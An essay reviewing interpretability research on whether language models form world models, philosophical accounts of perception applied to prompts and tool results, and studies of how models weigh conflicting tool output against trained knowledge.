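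These probes were small neural networks themselves, because linear probes had misread more than 20% of squares. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had been looking for the wrong thing. When they asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white, linear probes read up to 99.6% of squares correctly. Flipping a disc then required only an addition:

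$$x' = x + \alpha \, p_d$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $p_d$ is the probe's direction for a label such as "mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. This simpler method left 0.10 errors per case. It also shows that a failed probe is weak evidence that a representation is missing.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg turn such experiments into a definition. Let $w$ be a state of the world, $\alpha$ the process that turns it into input (a different use of the symbol), $f_1$ the part of the network that computes the activations, and $g$ the probe. The activations contain a world model if, at least approximately,

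$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w)$$

where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of that state. For Othello-GPT, $w$ is a game, $\alpha$ writes down its moves, and $\varphi(w)$ is the board. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ have to be simple, since a complicated enough probe could extract almost anything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" if no equally simple probe could read it from the input, and "causal" if changing it changes some aspect of the output as expected. They also allow for "local" world models, which a network uses only for certain inputs, and suspect that these are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

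### One board or many local rules

Othello-GPT passes both tests, but it doesn't always seem to compute the board before predicting a move. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about halfway through a game, it often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. By then most squares are full and many of the empty ones are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Flipping a disc still changed the predictions at this stage, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a simpler rule.

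According to Millière and Buckner, later research suggests that Othello-GPT computes the state of the board with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. For example, one rule might mark a disc as captured whenever the opponent has just played next to it, which would often be right.

A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game like Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. The paper proposes two stricter tests. If two lists of moves lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different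 positions, the model should allow some continuation after one that it rejects after the other. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an Othello model trained on random games passed, while one trained on human championship games failed.

In chess, too, models that nearly always make legal moves can represent the board incorrectly. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes matches between chess models and programs that choose moves meant to draw an illegal reply. Against most of the models, at least one of these programs succeeded almost every time.

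Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested models on new tasks. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems outside its training data. Then they trained it on a small set of examples to predict the force acting on each planet. A model that had found Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but this model's predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data it was applied to. Othello models given new tasks tended to treat boards alike when they had the same legal next moves, even if the discs were arranged differently.

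### The map of Manhattan

For the main example in their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each model learned to predict the next turn from a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, northeast, east". The predicted turns were almost always legal. But when the researchers drew the street map that a model's routes implied, it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. Performance also collapsed when they forced detours. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the real map.

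That conclusion now looks wrong for one of those models. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the most accurate model, which had learned from random walks through the city. For 99.6% of intersections, they could read the taxi's location from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. A probe could also read which intersection came next for 89% of legal turns, even though it had not been trained on the test intersections.

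The model also used this map. In one experiment, when the taxi was one move from its destination, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations to encode a different intersection, also one move away but in another direction. The model then chose the right move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when they inserted random intersections instead.

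Beckmann and colleagues traced the bad routes to how the model tracks its position. The representations of more than 4,500 intersections overlap in a small part of the activations. On long trips, which were rare in training, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can drown it out. The model may then make a turn that would be legal somewhere else. When they kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This check, of the kind Millière and Buckner suggest, indicates that many of the errors came from a false representation of the taxi's position, while the model's map was intact.

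Vafa and colleagues' behavioural tests could not distinguish a model with a bad map from one with a good map that tracks its location poorly. Beckmann and colleagues looked at 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The model's activations encoded the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test of whether the model allows the same continuations after both routes.

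The defence doesn't extend to the other taxi models. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from one trained on shortest routes. Random walks cover every street in many different orders, while shortest routes leave out much of the map's structure. The Othello results show the same difference between random and championship games. Both results suggest that a model learns as much structure as predicting its training data requires.

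Ordinary text covers only the parts of the world that people find worth mentioning. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that models trained on it end up with "partly inconsistent sketches" instead of a full map. This is a plausible extrapolation from games, but a model trained on trillions of words also learns from many descriptions of the same places, and these constrain one another.

### Geography in models trained on ordinary text

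The best-known evidence from larger models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who trained linear probes to predict the coordinates of nearly 40,000 places from the activations of Meta's Llama-2 language models. The probes accounted for about 90% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Similar probes predicted when historical figures had died. Gurnee and Tegmark took these results as evidence of "the basic ingredients of a world model".

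In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with static word vectors instead of a language model. These vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, and they accounted for 50 to 59% of the variation in coordinates. Words that don't state a location can together indicate one. The words most associated with eastern places included British spellings such as "organising", and those associated with southern places included "dengue".

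Static vectors for Wikipedia articles did better still, at 79%. Unlike word vectors, they distinguish places that share a name, so Paris in France and Paris in Texas have different vectors. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama-2 remained more precise, with half its predictions within about 760 kilometres of the right place, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors. But most of its success came from placing cities in the right country. A probe given only the average coordinates of each country would account for 96% of the variation. Within countries, Llama-2's ordering of places from south to north correlated only 0.35 with the true order. Every method also failed when the probe had to predict locations on a continent left out of its training.

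Much of what a probe decodes about Oslo could therefore reflect only that "Oslo" often appears near Norwegian words. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, such a representation may not count as learned, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. But those counts contain a map only because people wrote about a world arranged that way. Barenholtz claims only that decoding alone can't show that language models have world models, not that they lack them. The second test, intervention, is still missing for geography. In the taxi model, researchers changed the internal location and the next turn changed. A comparable result for geography would be that shifting a city's internal latitude also shifted all the model's answers about its climate, daylight and neighbours.

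Researchers have intervened on other features in large models. Barenholtz reports that Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that predict which emotion a character in a story is feeling, and that intervening on these directions changed the model's behaviour. Static word vectors can also classify emotions in stories that never name them, so the interventions are stronger evidence than the predictions. They show that the model uses the information, but not that it has a coherent model of how emotions work.

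Other recent work tests whether a language model can build a small world model from its context. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) gives a model observations from which it could infer how the points of a network are connected, then sets it a different task about the same network. The study uses probes to find the inferred connections and interventions to test whether the model uses them, and it reports that worked examples in the prompt lead the model to do so. Lepori and colleagues (2026), whom Beckmann and colleagues cite, had found that models sometimes form such representations but fail to use them. The taxi model had a similar problem. Because of such failures, a wrong answer does not show that a model lacks the relevant information.

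### Asking a text-only model to "see"

Text describes how things look and sound, so a model might learn something about sensory qualities from it. The evidence is mixed. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Nature Human Behaviour*, compared models' ratings of words with people's. According to the summary in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2025), the models matched people best on features unrelated to the senses or movement, and fell short on sensory and motor ones.

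Wang, Isola and Cheung gave image captions to Qwen3 models, which had learned only from text, and asked the models to imagine seeing what each caption described. They then compared the models' activations with those of DINOv2, a vision model trained only on images, when it was given the captioned images.

The two models' activations are not directly comparable, so the comparison uses similarities. For each caption $i$, take the $k$ other captions whose activations in the language model are most similar to its own, and call this set $N_k(i)$. Then take the $k$ images whose activations in the vision model are most similar to those of image $i$, and call this set $N'_k(i)$. The alignment score is the average overlap across all $n$ pairs:

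$$\text{Align} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_k(i) \cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 10 and four of a caption's 10 nearest neighbours match those of its image, the pair scores 0.4. A high average score means the language model groups captions much as the vision model groups the images.

Wang and colleagues had the language model write 128 tokens about each caption and averaged its activations over that text. Telling it to imagine seeing raised its alignment with the vision model, while telling it to imagine hearing raised its alignment with a model trained on sounds. One caption described nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice wrapped in an omelette. Without an instruction, the language model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. When told to imagine seeing, it wrote about rice, egg and shrimp,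 and the neighbours were other plates of food.

When Wang and colleagues appended ten random visual words to each caption as a control, alignment fell. It fell further when they replaced the captions with random visual words. The details therefore have to suit the scene, which requires stored knowledge of what fried rice looks like, for example. Removing sensory words from the model's own text also lowered alignment. The improvement seems to come from what the model writes, since the same instruction did not help when they measured activations before the model had written anything.

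Another experiment tested whether telling a text-only Qwen3 model to imagine seeing a scene helped it answer yes-or-no questions about pictures. A separate model that could process images wrote a caption for each picture, and the Qwen3 model answered from the caption. With the instruction, its score rose from 64.78 to 67.14 across 2,334 questions. The gain is small, and the caption was the only information the model received about each picture. The instruction may have helped it use the caption, but it could not supply anything the caption left out.

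These results are compatible with Xu and colleagues' findings. Alignment measures whether things that look alike have similar representations, and a model can score well on this while misjudging how strongly people associate a word with touch or movement. The two studies also used different models and methods, and Wang and colleagues found their effect only once a model had written at some length.

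The word "perceive" in Wang and colleagues' title is harder to defend. In their experiments, the model behaves as if it had visual evidence that nobody gave it. Telling the model to see a caption can even lead it away from the scene described. When told to see the caption for a map of a region on Mars called Suess, it began speculating about Dr. Seuss. They warn that such prompts may produce details the input does not support, a more serious problem when a user expects the model to describe a real picture.

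### How a scene can affect the next word

A model's weights also determine how it uses its input. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how this ability develops in small models trained from scratch. The training data were transcripts of conversations with young children, with notes on what was happening at the time. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so to the untrained model, "book" in a note and "book" in speech had no more in common than "book" and "horse".

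They then measured whether a book in the scene made the spoken word "book" more predictable than some other object did. For a word $v$ and a different word $u$, in a surrounding text $c$, the gain is the average of

$$\log \frac{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c, v_{\text{scene}})}{P(v_{\text{speech}} \mid c, u_{\text{scene}})}$$

If the model gives the spoken word "book" a probability of 0.2 when the note mentions a book and 0.05 when it mentions a toy, the gain is $\log 4$, or about 1.4. A gain of zero would mean the scene made no difference. Wu and colleagues found that training produced a positive gain, which simple counts of words occurring together could not fully explain.

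The connection between scene and speech was concentrated in the middle layers. A few attention heads, the parallel components through which attention works, carried information from the scene to the position where the model predicted the next spoken word. In one example, the scene described a child painting a picture of a horse, and the speech so far was "my favorite animal is the". A single head in layer 7 linked the scene's "horse" to the prediction. The same pattern appeared when Wu and colleagues replaced the notes with the output of a vision model that had processed a photograph. It did not appear in an older type of network that compresses all its earlier input into one running summary.

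Wu and colleagues call this symbol grounding, but in the transcript experiments the grounding is relational, connecting one kind of token with another. The version with photographs comes closer to Harnad's sensorimotor sense. Neither experiment tests whether training selected these states for tracking the world, which Coelho Mollo and Millière require for reference. Both show that training can create a mechanism by which evidence in the context changes a model's output, though this works only if the context contains evidence.

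Othello-GPT has the same limitation. Its weights store regularities of the game, and it works out the current board from the moves in its context. If someone knocked a disc off a real board, the internal board would stay the same until the list of moves changed. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc on the internal board, the model predicted moves for the altered position, which existed only in its activations. A language model could likewise have an excellent stored model of Oslo, including its location, how often it rains there in October and what wet streets look like. If its context contained only a question about whether it was raining there, its activations would be the same on a rainy afternoon as on a dry one, so even a perfectly accurate stored model would not meet the first working condition for perceiving.

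## Whether reading prompts and tool results counts as perceiving

Unlike a stored model of Oslo, a tool result can reflect the current weather there, so an answer based on it can change with the weather. Under the three working conditions, a language model that uses such a result might perceive that it is raining. But a thermostat arguably meets those conditions too, and so does a language model that repeats what a user at a window has told it. Most philosophical theories of perception require more, though they differ on what.

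### Text as a sense, and thought without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers has come close to saying that a language model senses its text. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he examines an argument that he finds behind many doubts about language models:

1. Language models have no senses.
2. Nothing can think unless it has, or once had, senses.
3. So language models cannot think.

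Chalmers questions both premises. Whether the first is true depends on what counts as a sense. Human sight takes in information from outside, involves rich experience, and represents things in an analogue way, somewhat as a picture does. Text input clearly has the first feature but may lack the other two. Chalmers adopts a working definition that requires only one of the three, so text input counts as a sense. The slides for the original talk, *Can Large Language Models Think?* (2023), call it "arguably a textual sense".

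Chalmers defined senses broadly to be fair to opponents who claim that thought requires them, since the more things count as senses, the harder that claim is to refute. He did not mean to show that reading text is like seeing. A textual sense would also be first of all a sense for text. Chalmers says that a system told "I am conscious" could at least know that it was receiving those words, but whether it could also know that the speaker was conscious depends on how testimony works. Similarly, a model might detect the word "rain" without perceiving any rain, just as someone can read a letter about a storm without seeing the storm.

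Chalmers begins his reply to the second premise with a thought experiment by the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna. A man comes into existence floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching one another. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. Since this man has senses he isn't using, Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that never had any senses and has no mental imagery. It might be an AI system with no inputs that works out that one plus one is two and then proves there are infinitely many primes.

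Chalmers takes the lack of an obvious contradiction in this description as a reason to believe a pure thinker is possible, unless something in the nature of thought rules it out. He considers the views that all thinking involves sensory representation, the environment, the body or action, and in each case finds good support only for the weaker claim that some thinking does. For example, the concept of two need not have a sensory component, even if the concept of red has one. He admits that these arguments are quick and that someone could still discover a hidden link between thought and the senses.

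A pure thinker could think "I think, therefore I am", or consider the hypothesis that certain quantities obey certain laws, but it could not fully grasp "red" or "loud", or single out an object it was perceiving as "that one". It would probably also lack the concepts of Barack Obama and water, because it would have no connection with either. Chalmers then adds the ability to receive and produce language, which makes the pure thinker more like a language model. It could now pick up "Obama" and "water" from what others told it, and learn a good deal about the world.

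A model trained only on text would still have an incomplete grasp of "red", like Mary, a character in a thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. Chalmers cites research by Ellie Pavlick and others suggesting that models trained on text arrange colours much as models trained with images do. A model could therefore learn how red relates to orange and pink without any experience of red.

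Chalmers argues that a lack of senses would not prevent a model from thinking, though he does not argue that any current model thinks. If he is right, a model might think about the rain in Oslo without perceiving anything. Whether a tool result lets it perceive the rain depends on what connects a perceiver with the thing it perceives.

### The right kind of cause

Suppose there is a clock on a shelf and it looks to someone as if there is one, but an expert is producing this impression by stimulating the person's brain. The impression would be the same without the clock. In *The Causal Theory of Perception* (1961), H. P. Grice judges that this person does not see the clock. He concludes that to perceive an object, a person must have an impression that the object helped to cause.

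If a model uses only its weights to output "It is raining in Oslo", it fails this test even when it is raining there. A working weather tool restores the causal connection but adds other causes. Grice noticed a similar problem with human sight. If several objects on a dark night are each lit by a concealed torch, each torch affects how its object looks, but an observer sees the objects and not the torches. A tool result also has many causes, including the rain, the sensor, the weather company's server and the program that made the request. Anyone defending a causal theory has to explain which of these, if any, the model perceives.

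Grice explained the right kind of cause by pointing to clear cases instead of defining it. One is the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand there. He left specialists to discover what these cases have in common, and thought we might want an expert to compare a creature's unusual sense organs with the human eye. A weather service has little in common with an eye, so reading its output as a tool result is a poor candidate for perception on this approach, though Grice's theory does not strictly exclude it. Perceiving also requires an impression on his theory, and it is unclear whether models have impressions.

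Grice's argument relies on readers sharing his judgements about the cases. Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke tested this in *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception* by asking people whether they would "see" the object in similar scenarios. The answers did not strongly support a causal condition, but at most a weaker one, roughly that nothing blocks the view. This makes it doubtful that causation is part of what people ordinarily mean by "see", though a theory of perception might still need a causal condition.

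David Lewis thought that a process could count as seeing without resembling normal human vision. In *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, Lewis (1980) describes a prosthetic eye made from a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain. If it gives a blind person visual experiences that match the scene, Lewis says, that person sees. In a second example, a blind person wears a light meter that switches on electrodes whenever the scene is bright enough. The electrodes always produce an experience of the same landscape, which happens to be in front of the person. The scene has caused a matching experience, but the person does not see it, because any other bright scene would have caused the same experience.

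Lewis's condition therefore concerns what would have happened if the scene had been different. He states it in words, but it is easy to put in symbols. Let $E(s)$ be the experience that a scene $s$ would cause. There must be a large class $S$ of possible scenes, divided into many subclasses, such that:

$$E(s) \text{ closely matches } s \quad \text{for every } s \text{ in } S$$

$$E(s) \neq E(s') \quad \text{whenever } s \text{ and } s' \text{ belong to different subclasses}$$

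On this view, seeing is the ability to tell scenes apart, and it comes in degrees. A tool that returns only "rain" or "dry" distinguishes two conditions, which is hardly better than the light meter. A thermometer that shows whole degrees from −30 to 40 distinguishes 71 temperatures. A photograph of a street can distinguish an enormous number of scenes. Lewis expected borderline cases, such as rudimentary prosthetic vision, and most tool results would either be borderline or not count as seeing.

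He also described a prosthetic eye that works only when a loose wire happens to touch its contact. The person sees at those moments, however rare. By the same reasoning, a weather service that often fails could still connect a model with the weather when it works.

In Lewis's hardest case, a person's eye works normally, but a censor stands ready to produce the same experience if the scene changes. The censor never has to act, but Lewis still denies that the person sees, because they could not have told this scene from any other. A model is in the same position if it reads "rain" in a tool result and answers that it is raining, but would have given the same answer after reading "dry". The tool result may have helped to cause the answer, but the model was not discriminating between wet and dry days. Changing the result and checking whether the answer changes measures input dependence. This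 tests only part of Lewis's condition, because the result must also depend on the weather.

Lewis wrote about visual experience, which a model may not have. But he offered his condition as sufficient for seeing, not necessary, and left open whether a state that only played the role of visual experience would be enough.

### Registering and perceiving

Tyler Burge thinks perceiving requires more than a state that varies with the surroundings. In *Reply to Block* (2014), he distinguishes it from merely registering information. The first states in the visual system vary with the light that reaches the eye, and doing so is their function, but Burge thinks that they, unlike perceptual states, cannot be accurate or inaccurate. Perceptual states depend on what psychologists call constancies, which are capacities to represent the same feature under widely varying stimulation. When someone tilts a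 coin, for example, its image on the retina becomes an ellipse, but the coin still looks round.

Burge's standard is stricter than Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for reference, which concern the information a state carries and its history of selection. The states that Burge describes as registering information seem to meet both conditions, but he denies that they represent anything. In an interview with Carlos Muñoz-Suárez, *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014), he says that explanations in terms of information and function are not specific enough to account for states that can be accurate or inaccurate. On his view, a thermostat would register temperature without perceiving it.

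A language model has something like perceptual constancy for words. It can treat "rain", "precipitation 2 mm" and the German "Regen", which different weather services might return, as the same information. Burge would probably class this ability as conceptual. He holds that perceptual states belong to a particular sense, such as sight or touch, and have the structure of a phrase like "that round thing", while beliefs have the structure of whole sentences. People can perceive a shape or think about it, but they can only think about an economic recession. A model takes in "recession" from a tool result in the same way as "rain", which suggests that reading a tool result is closer to thought than to perception.

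Images are better candidates for perception. If a model represented a street as wet at noon, at dusk and under orange street lamps, and the relevant internal state tracked the wetness rather than the brightness of the pixels, that would be a constancy of the kind Burge describes. Researchers could look for one with probes and interventions like those they used on Othello-GPT.

### Perceiving by acting

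O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, describe seeing as a way of exploring and reject the idea that the experience of seeing comes from an internal picture of the world. A person who sees has mastered laws that connect movements with changes in sensory input. The image on the retina shifts and distorts when the eyes turn, goes blank when they close, and expands when the body moves forward. Hearing follows different laws. Blinking has no effect on a sound, but turning the head changes the delay between its arrival at each ear. O'Regan and Noë think seeing differs from hearing because of these laws.

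O'Regan and Noë's main illustration resembles tool use. Engineers are steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a sea monster mixes up the cables, and the screens and dials on the control panel stop making sense. By pressing buttons and watching what changes, the engineers can work out which lever moves which part and which light belongs to which sensor. They compare the engineers' position with that of the brain, which receives only nerve signals. A model that is connected to unfamiliar tools and receives every result as tokens is in much the same position.

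On this account, a single tool result is not enough for perception, whatever it contains. A model that calls a weather tool once for Oslo and receives "rain" has not explored its surroundings. An agent, meaning a model that calls tools repeatedly and chooses each call in light of earlier results, comes closer. It could check one district after another until it found where the rain stopped, or turn a camera and check whether the puddles moved across the image as expected. It would also have to predict how its actions should change the results. An agent that edits a program, runs it again and correctly predicts how the output will change has this kind of mastery, though only of a very small environment.

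### Prediction corrected by the senses

Some theories make human perception sound rather like text generation. According to predictive processing, the brain constantly predicts the signals arriving from the senses and uses its errors to revise its best guess about what is out there. Perception is that best guess. The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Anil Seth are prominent supporters of this view, and people often sum it up by calling perception a "controlled hallucination". If this view is right, a language model's reliance on prediction is no reason to deny that it perceives.

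But the two kinds of prediction differ in what corrects them. If someone expects dry pavement and steps in a puddle, their senses correct them whether or not they thought to check. Pretraining corrects a language model's predictions too, but when the model is in use, nothing automatically compares its sentences with the world. A tool result can change what the model writes next only after a person or program has put it in the context.

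Predictive processing also faces a problem about human perception. When a prediction is right, there is no error to pass on, so an object seems to affect the brain only through the absence of a signal. *Perception as Controlled Hallucination* argues that a person perceives an object only if the object produces their experience, and that absences cannot produce anything. It concludes that if predictive processing is true, many apparent cases of perception are hallucinations that happen to be accurate.

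Lewis could reject this conclusion. He remarked that normal vision might be "riddled with" causes that consist in something not happening. His account requires only that a different scene would have produced an error, and so a different experience. The same reply applies to a model that expected "rain" and received it. "Rain" left the model's answer unchanged, but that does not matter as long as "dry" would have changed it.

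Clark also co-wrote *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024), which uses the predictive view to contrast living things with generative AI. An organism has to control its interactions with the world to stay alive, so it needs to predict how its actions will change what it senses. Each action tests those predictions. Generative AI learns its models without this kind of testing, so Pezzulo and colleagues call the models passive. They consider such testing essential for developing genuine understanding.

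Acting does have an advantage, because a passive learner could mistake a sign for a cause. Weather records show that barometers fall before rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make it rain. Yet people write about their experiments, so a model trained on text can learn from what they did. Agents also intervene when they run code or move a camera, and some training rewards them for the outcomes. The objection is therefore strongest against a chatbot that learned only from text and does nothing but answer. Even then, it mainly concerns how the chatbot came to understand things. A system that learned passively might still detect what is in front of a camera now.

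### Five inputs compared

The theories differ on whether a model perceives what it receives. The table's middle columns show the results of the tests proposed by Grice, Lewis, Burge, and O'Regan and Noë, in that order.

| Input | Causal route | What it can distinguish | Constancy | Exploration | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's statement that it is raining | Through the user's senses and beliefs | Whatever the user mentions | Only across wordings | Asking the user more | Testimony |
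| A news page reporting rain | Through a writer's beliefs | Whatever the writer mentioned | Only across wordings | Finding other pages | Testimony, possibly out of date |
| A thermometer reading | Through a sensor | One quantity, in steps | None needed | Taking more readings | Reading an instrument |
| A live camera image | Through light and a sensor | Very many scenes | Possible | Only if the model can move the camera | Seeing through a device |
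| Output of code the model has just run | Through the computer's operations | Whatever the code measures | Only across wordings | Changing the code and running it again | Carrying out an experiment |

The user's statement is testimony because it depends on what the user believes. Lewis remarked that a prosthetic eye seems a more convincing case of seeing without parts that have "wills of their own", but he refused to make this a requirement. His account therefore draws no sharp line between a user at a window and a rain sensor. Separating them is still useful in practice because a user may lie, joke or misremember. The news page may also be out of date. If the rain has stopped since this morning, the page still reports it, so a model cannot learn the current weather from the page alone.

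A thermometer's reading doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the weather, but it would still be odd to say that a model perceives the temperature when it receives that reading as text. When a person indoors reads a thermometer outside the window, we would normally say that they see the thermometer and know the temperature, not that they perceive the temperature.

A live camera image is the strongest candidate for perception of the five on Lewis's account, and the only real candidate on Burge's. But Floridi and colleagues hold that images, like search results, only give a model more content and don't connect it with the scene. Philosophers also disagree about Walton's claim that people who look at photographs see the things photographed. *Objects, Seeing, and Object-Seeing* accepts this as a claim about what causes the viewer's impressions, but not as a claim about which objects the viewer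 sees.

Chalmers notes that a program could write out an image's data as text and give that to a model. The model processes both images and text as sequences of numbers, and a powerful enough model might use the two versions equally well. It is then hard to explain why only the image should count as sensory input. Perhaps both count, perhaps neither does, or perhaps only the image does because images play a different role in the system. Chalmers tentatively prefers to count both.

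This makes sense on Lewis's account, because a full list of pixel values preserves every difference between scenes that the image does. A caption such as "a wet street" loses nearly all of them. Most text fails to qualify mainly because it preserves so little of the scene, and its being text matters less. Burge has more reason to favour the third answer, since he thinks perceptual representations have an image-like format.

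How to classify the output of code depends on what the code does. If a model writes a program that counts the lines in a file, the output depends on the file, and the model can change the program and try again. If the program only fetches a weather report, its output is no more reliable than the report. If it prints a sentence the model wrote, the model learns only that the program ran. On O'Regan and Noë's account, a model examining the file this way may be closer to perceiving than one looking through a fixed camera, while Burge would say it is reading text. Philosophers developed these theories for people and other animals, which usually have fine discrimination, constancy and movement together, whereas AI systems can have one without the others.

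### Going to look at the pot

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, prefers to ask when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief". In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he argues that nothing has beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world. A bare language model, which takes in tokens and returns probabilities, cannot do this. He allows that such a model contains knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopedia does.

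A later note, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024), gives the example of asking someone whether a pot across the room is full of water. A person can walk over, look inside and report back, which a simple chatbot cannot do. Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations like this. He thinks the word becomes more apt for AI systems as developers add image input, then actions such as retrieving web pages and running code, and then a robot's body or an avatar in a virtual world. He presents this as a claim about how to use the word, not a discovery about what belief really is.

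These additions also bring a system closer to perception on Lewis's account and on O'Regan and Noë's, because they let it distinguish more situations and explore them. None of them guarantees perception, however. Shanahan warned in 2022 that a model might say a photograph shows a dog because it contains a kennel. By Lewis's standard, that model does not see the dog, since it would give the same answer if someone removed the dog and left the kennel.

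An agent that can request a photograph of the pot now comes fairly close to going and looking. It can find that the pot is empty, correct what it said before, and choose its next action accordingly. But the correction may not last. In another of Shanahan's examples, Alice checks on Wikipedia that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and the check changes her. The agent's weights, however, stay the same, so it will have no record of the pot in its next conversation unless the surrounding program saved one and put it in the context.

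### The model or the whole system

The system around a bare language model includes the program that runs the conversation, the tools and any saved notes. Shanahan thinks it makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, but not whether the bare model does. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask a similar question about representation. Representational content might belong to the base model, the whole system at one moment, a planning component, or a loop of tool calls over time. They suggest that different parts might acquire content in different ways.

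With the weather tool, if the perceiver must be the model, the weather station is outside it and sends it text, so the model is like someone reading a printout. If the perceiver could be the whole system, the station's sensor might be one of its sense organs, and the tokens would be like signals in an optic nerve. Ordinary speech supports the second description, since we say that a person sees the street, not that part of the person's brain receives reports about it. Lewis's example of a prosthetic eye does too. He found the device more convincing with its computer implanted in the body than in a knapsack, and least convincing with the computer in a fixed place, linked by radio, but he thought the person would see in all three cases.

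This reasoning can go too far, since a public weather service may answer queries from thousands of programs, and it would be strange if they all shared a sense organ. A chatbot that occasionally queries the service and gets back a line of text is better described as consulting an instrument. The case for perception is much stronger for a robot that continually receives images from its own camera and moves to get a better view.

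## How models weigh new input against what they learned in training

A tool result can affect a model's answer only if the model uses it, whether or not reading it counts as perceiving. On many questions the model also has knowledge from training, which can disagree with the result. Either may be wrong, since a weather service can return data for the wrong city and training text can be mistaken or out of date.

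### Combining two fallible sources

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. A model's stored knowledge gives A a probability of 90%, and a tool then reports B. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the odds before the report by how much more likely the report is if B is true than if A is:

$$\frac{P(B \mid \text{report})}{P(A \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(B)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid B)}{P(\text{report} \mid A)}$$

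If the tool is right 95% of the time, the odds of B over A are $\frac{0.10}{0.90} \times \frac{0.95}{0.05}$, or about 2.1 to 1, so B is about 68% likely. If the tool is right only 80% of the time, B is about 31% likely. An ideal reasoner would switch to B in the first case and keep A in the second. The two answers are equally likely when the tool is right 90% of the time, which matches the confidence in the stored answer.

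A model should give its stored knowledge little weight when judging this afternoon's weather. If it rains on 40% of October afternoons in Oslo and a service that is right 95% of the time reports rain, the probability of rain is about 93%. But a model should not accept a claim from an equally reliable tool that the capital of Norway is Bergen.

When two of their senses conflict, people come fairly close to this ideal, giving more weight to the more reliable one. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested whether models that accept images do something similar. They gave four small open models a question with a passage and an image that supported different answers, such as a description of a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. They then made the passage less reliable by replacing words at random, or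 the image by blurring it.

With logarithms, the multiplication in Bayes' rule becomes addition, and their formula is

$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log of the odds the model gives to the passage's answer over the image's, and $\pi_0$ is the same quantity when the model has only the question. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how far the passage and the image each shift those odds on their own. For an ideal reasoner with independent sources, both weights $\beta$ would be 1. Barua and colleagues chose the weights using cases in which at most one source was degraded, then predicted the answers when both were. The formula accounted for 80 to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in the fourth. A rule that followed the more convincing source accounted for 45 to 61%, so the models seem to blend their sources.

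This makes the models resemble ideal reasoners in only one respect. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ measure how strongly a source influences a particular model, whether or not that influence is warranted. A model could follow the formula closely and still rely far too much on a bad source.

### When a tool contradicts a correct answer

To test whether a model relies too much on its tools, researchers have to know which source is right in each case. Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026), in *MemToC*, therefore supplied the tool results themselves. They used 542 factual questions with short, verifiable answers. Each model first answered from its weights alone. It then received the same question with a record of a tool call that returned a correct answer, a plausible falsehood, an error or nothing. Combining these four outcomes with three versions of the instructions made 6,504 test cases.

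One question was which actor played Colonel Sherman T. Potter in the television series *M\*A\*S\*H*. Without a tool, a model correctly answered Harry Morgan. When the tool returned "McLean Stevenson", who had played a different commanding officer in the series, the model gave that answer instead.

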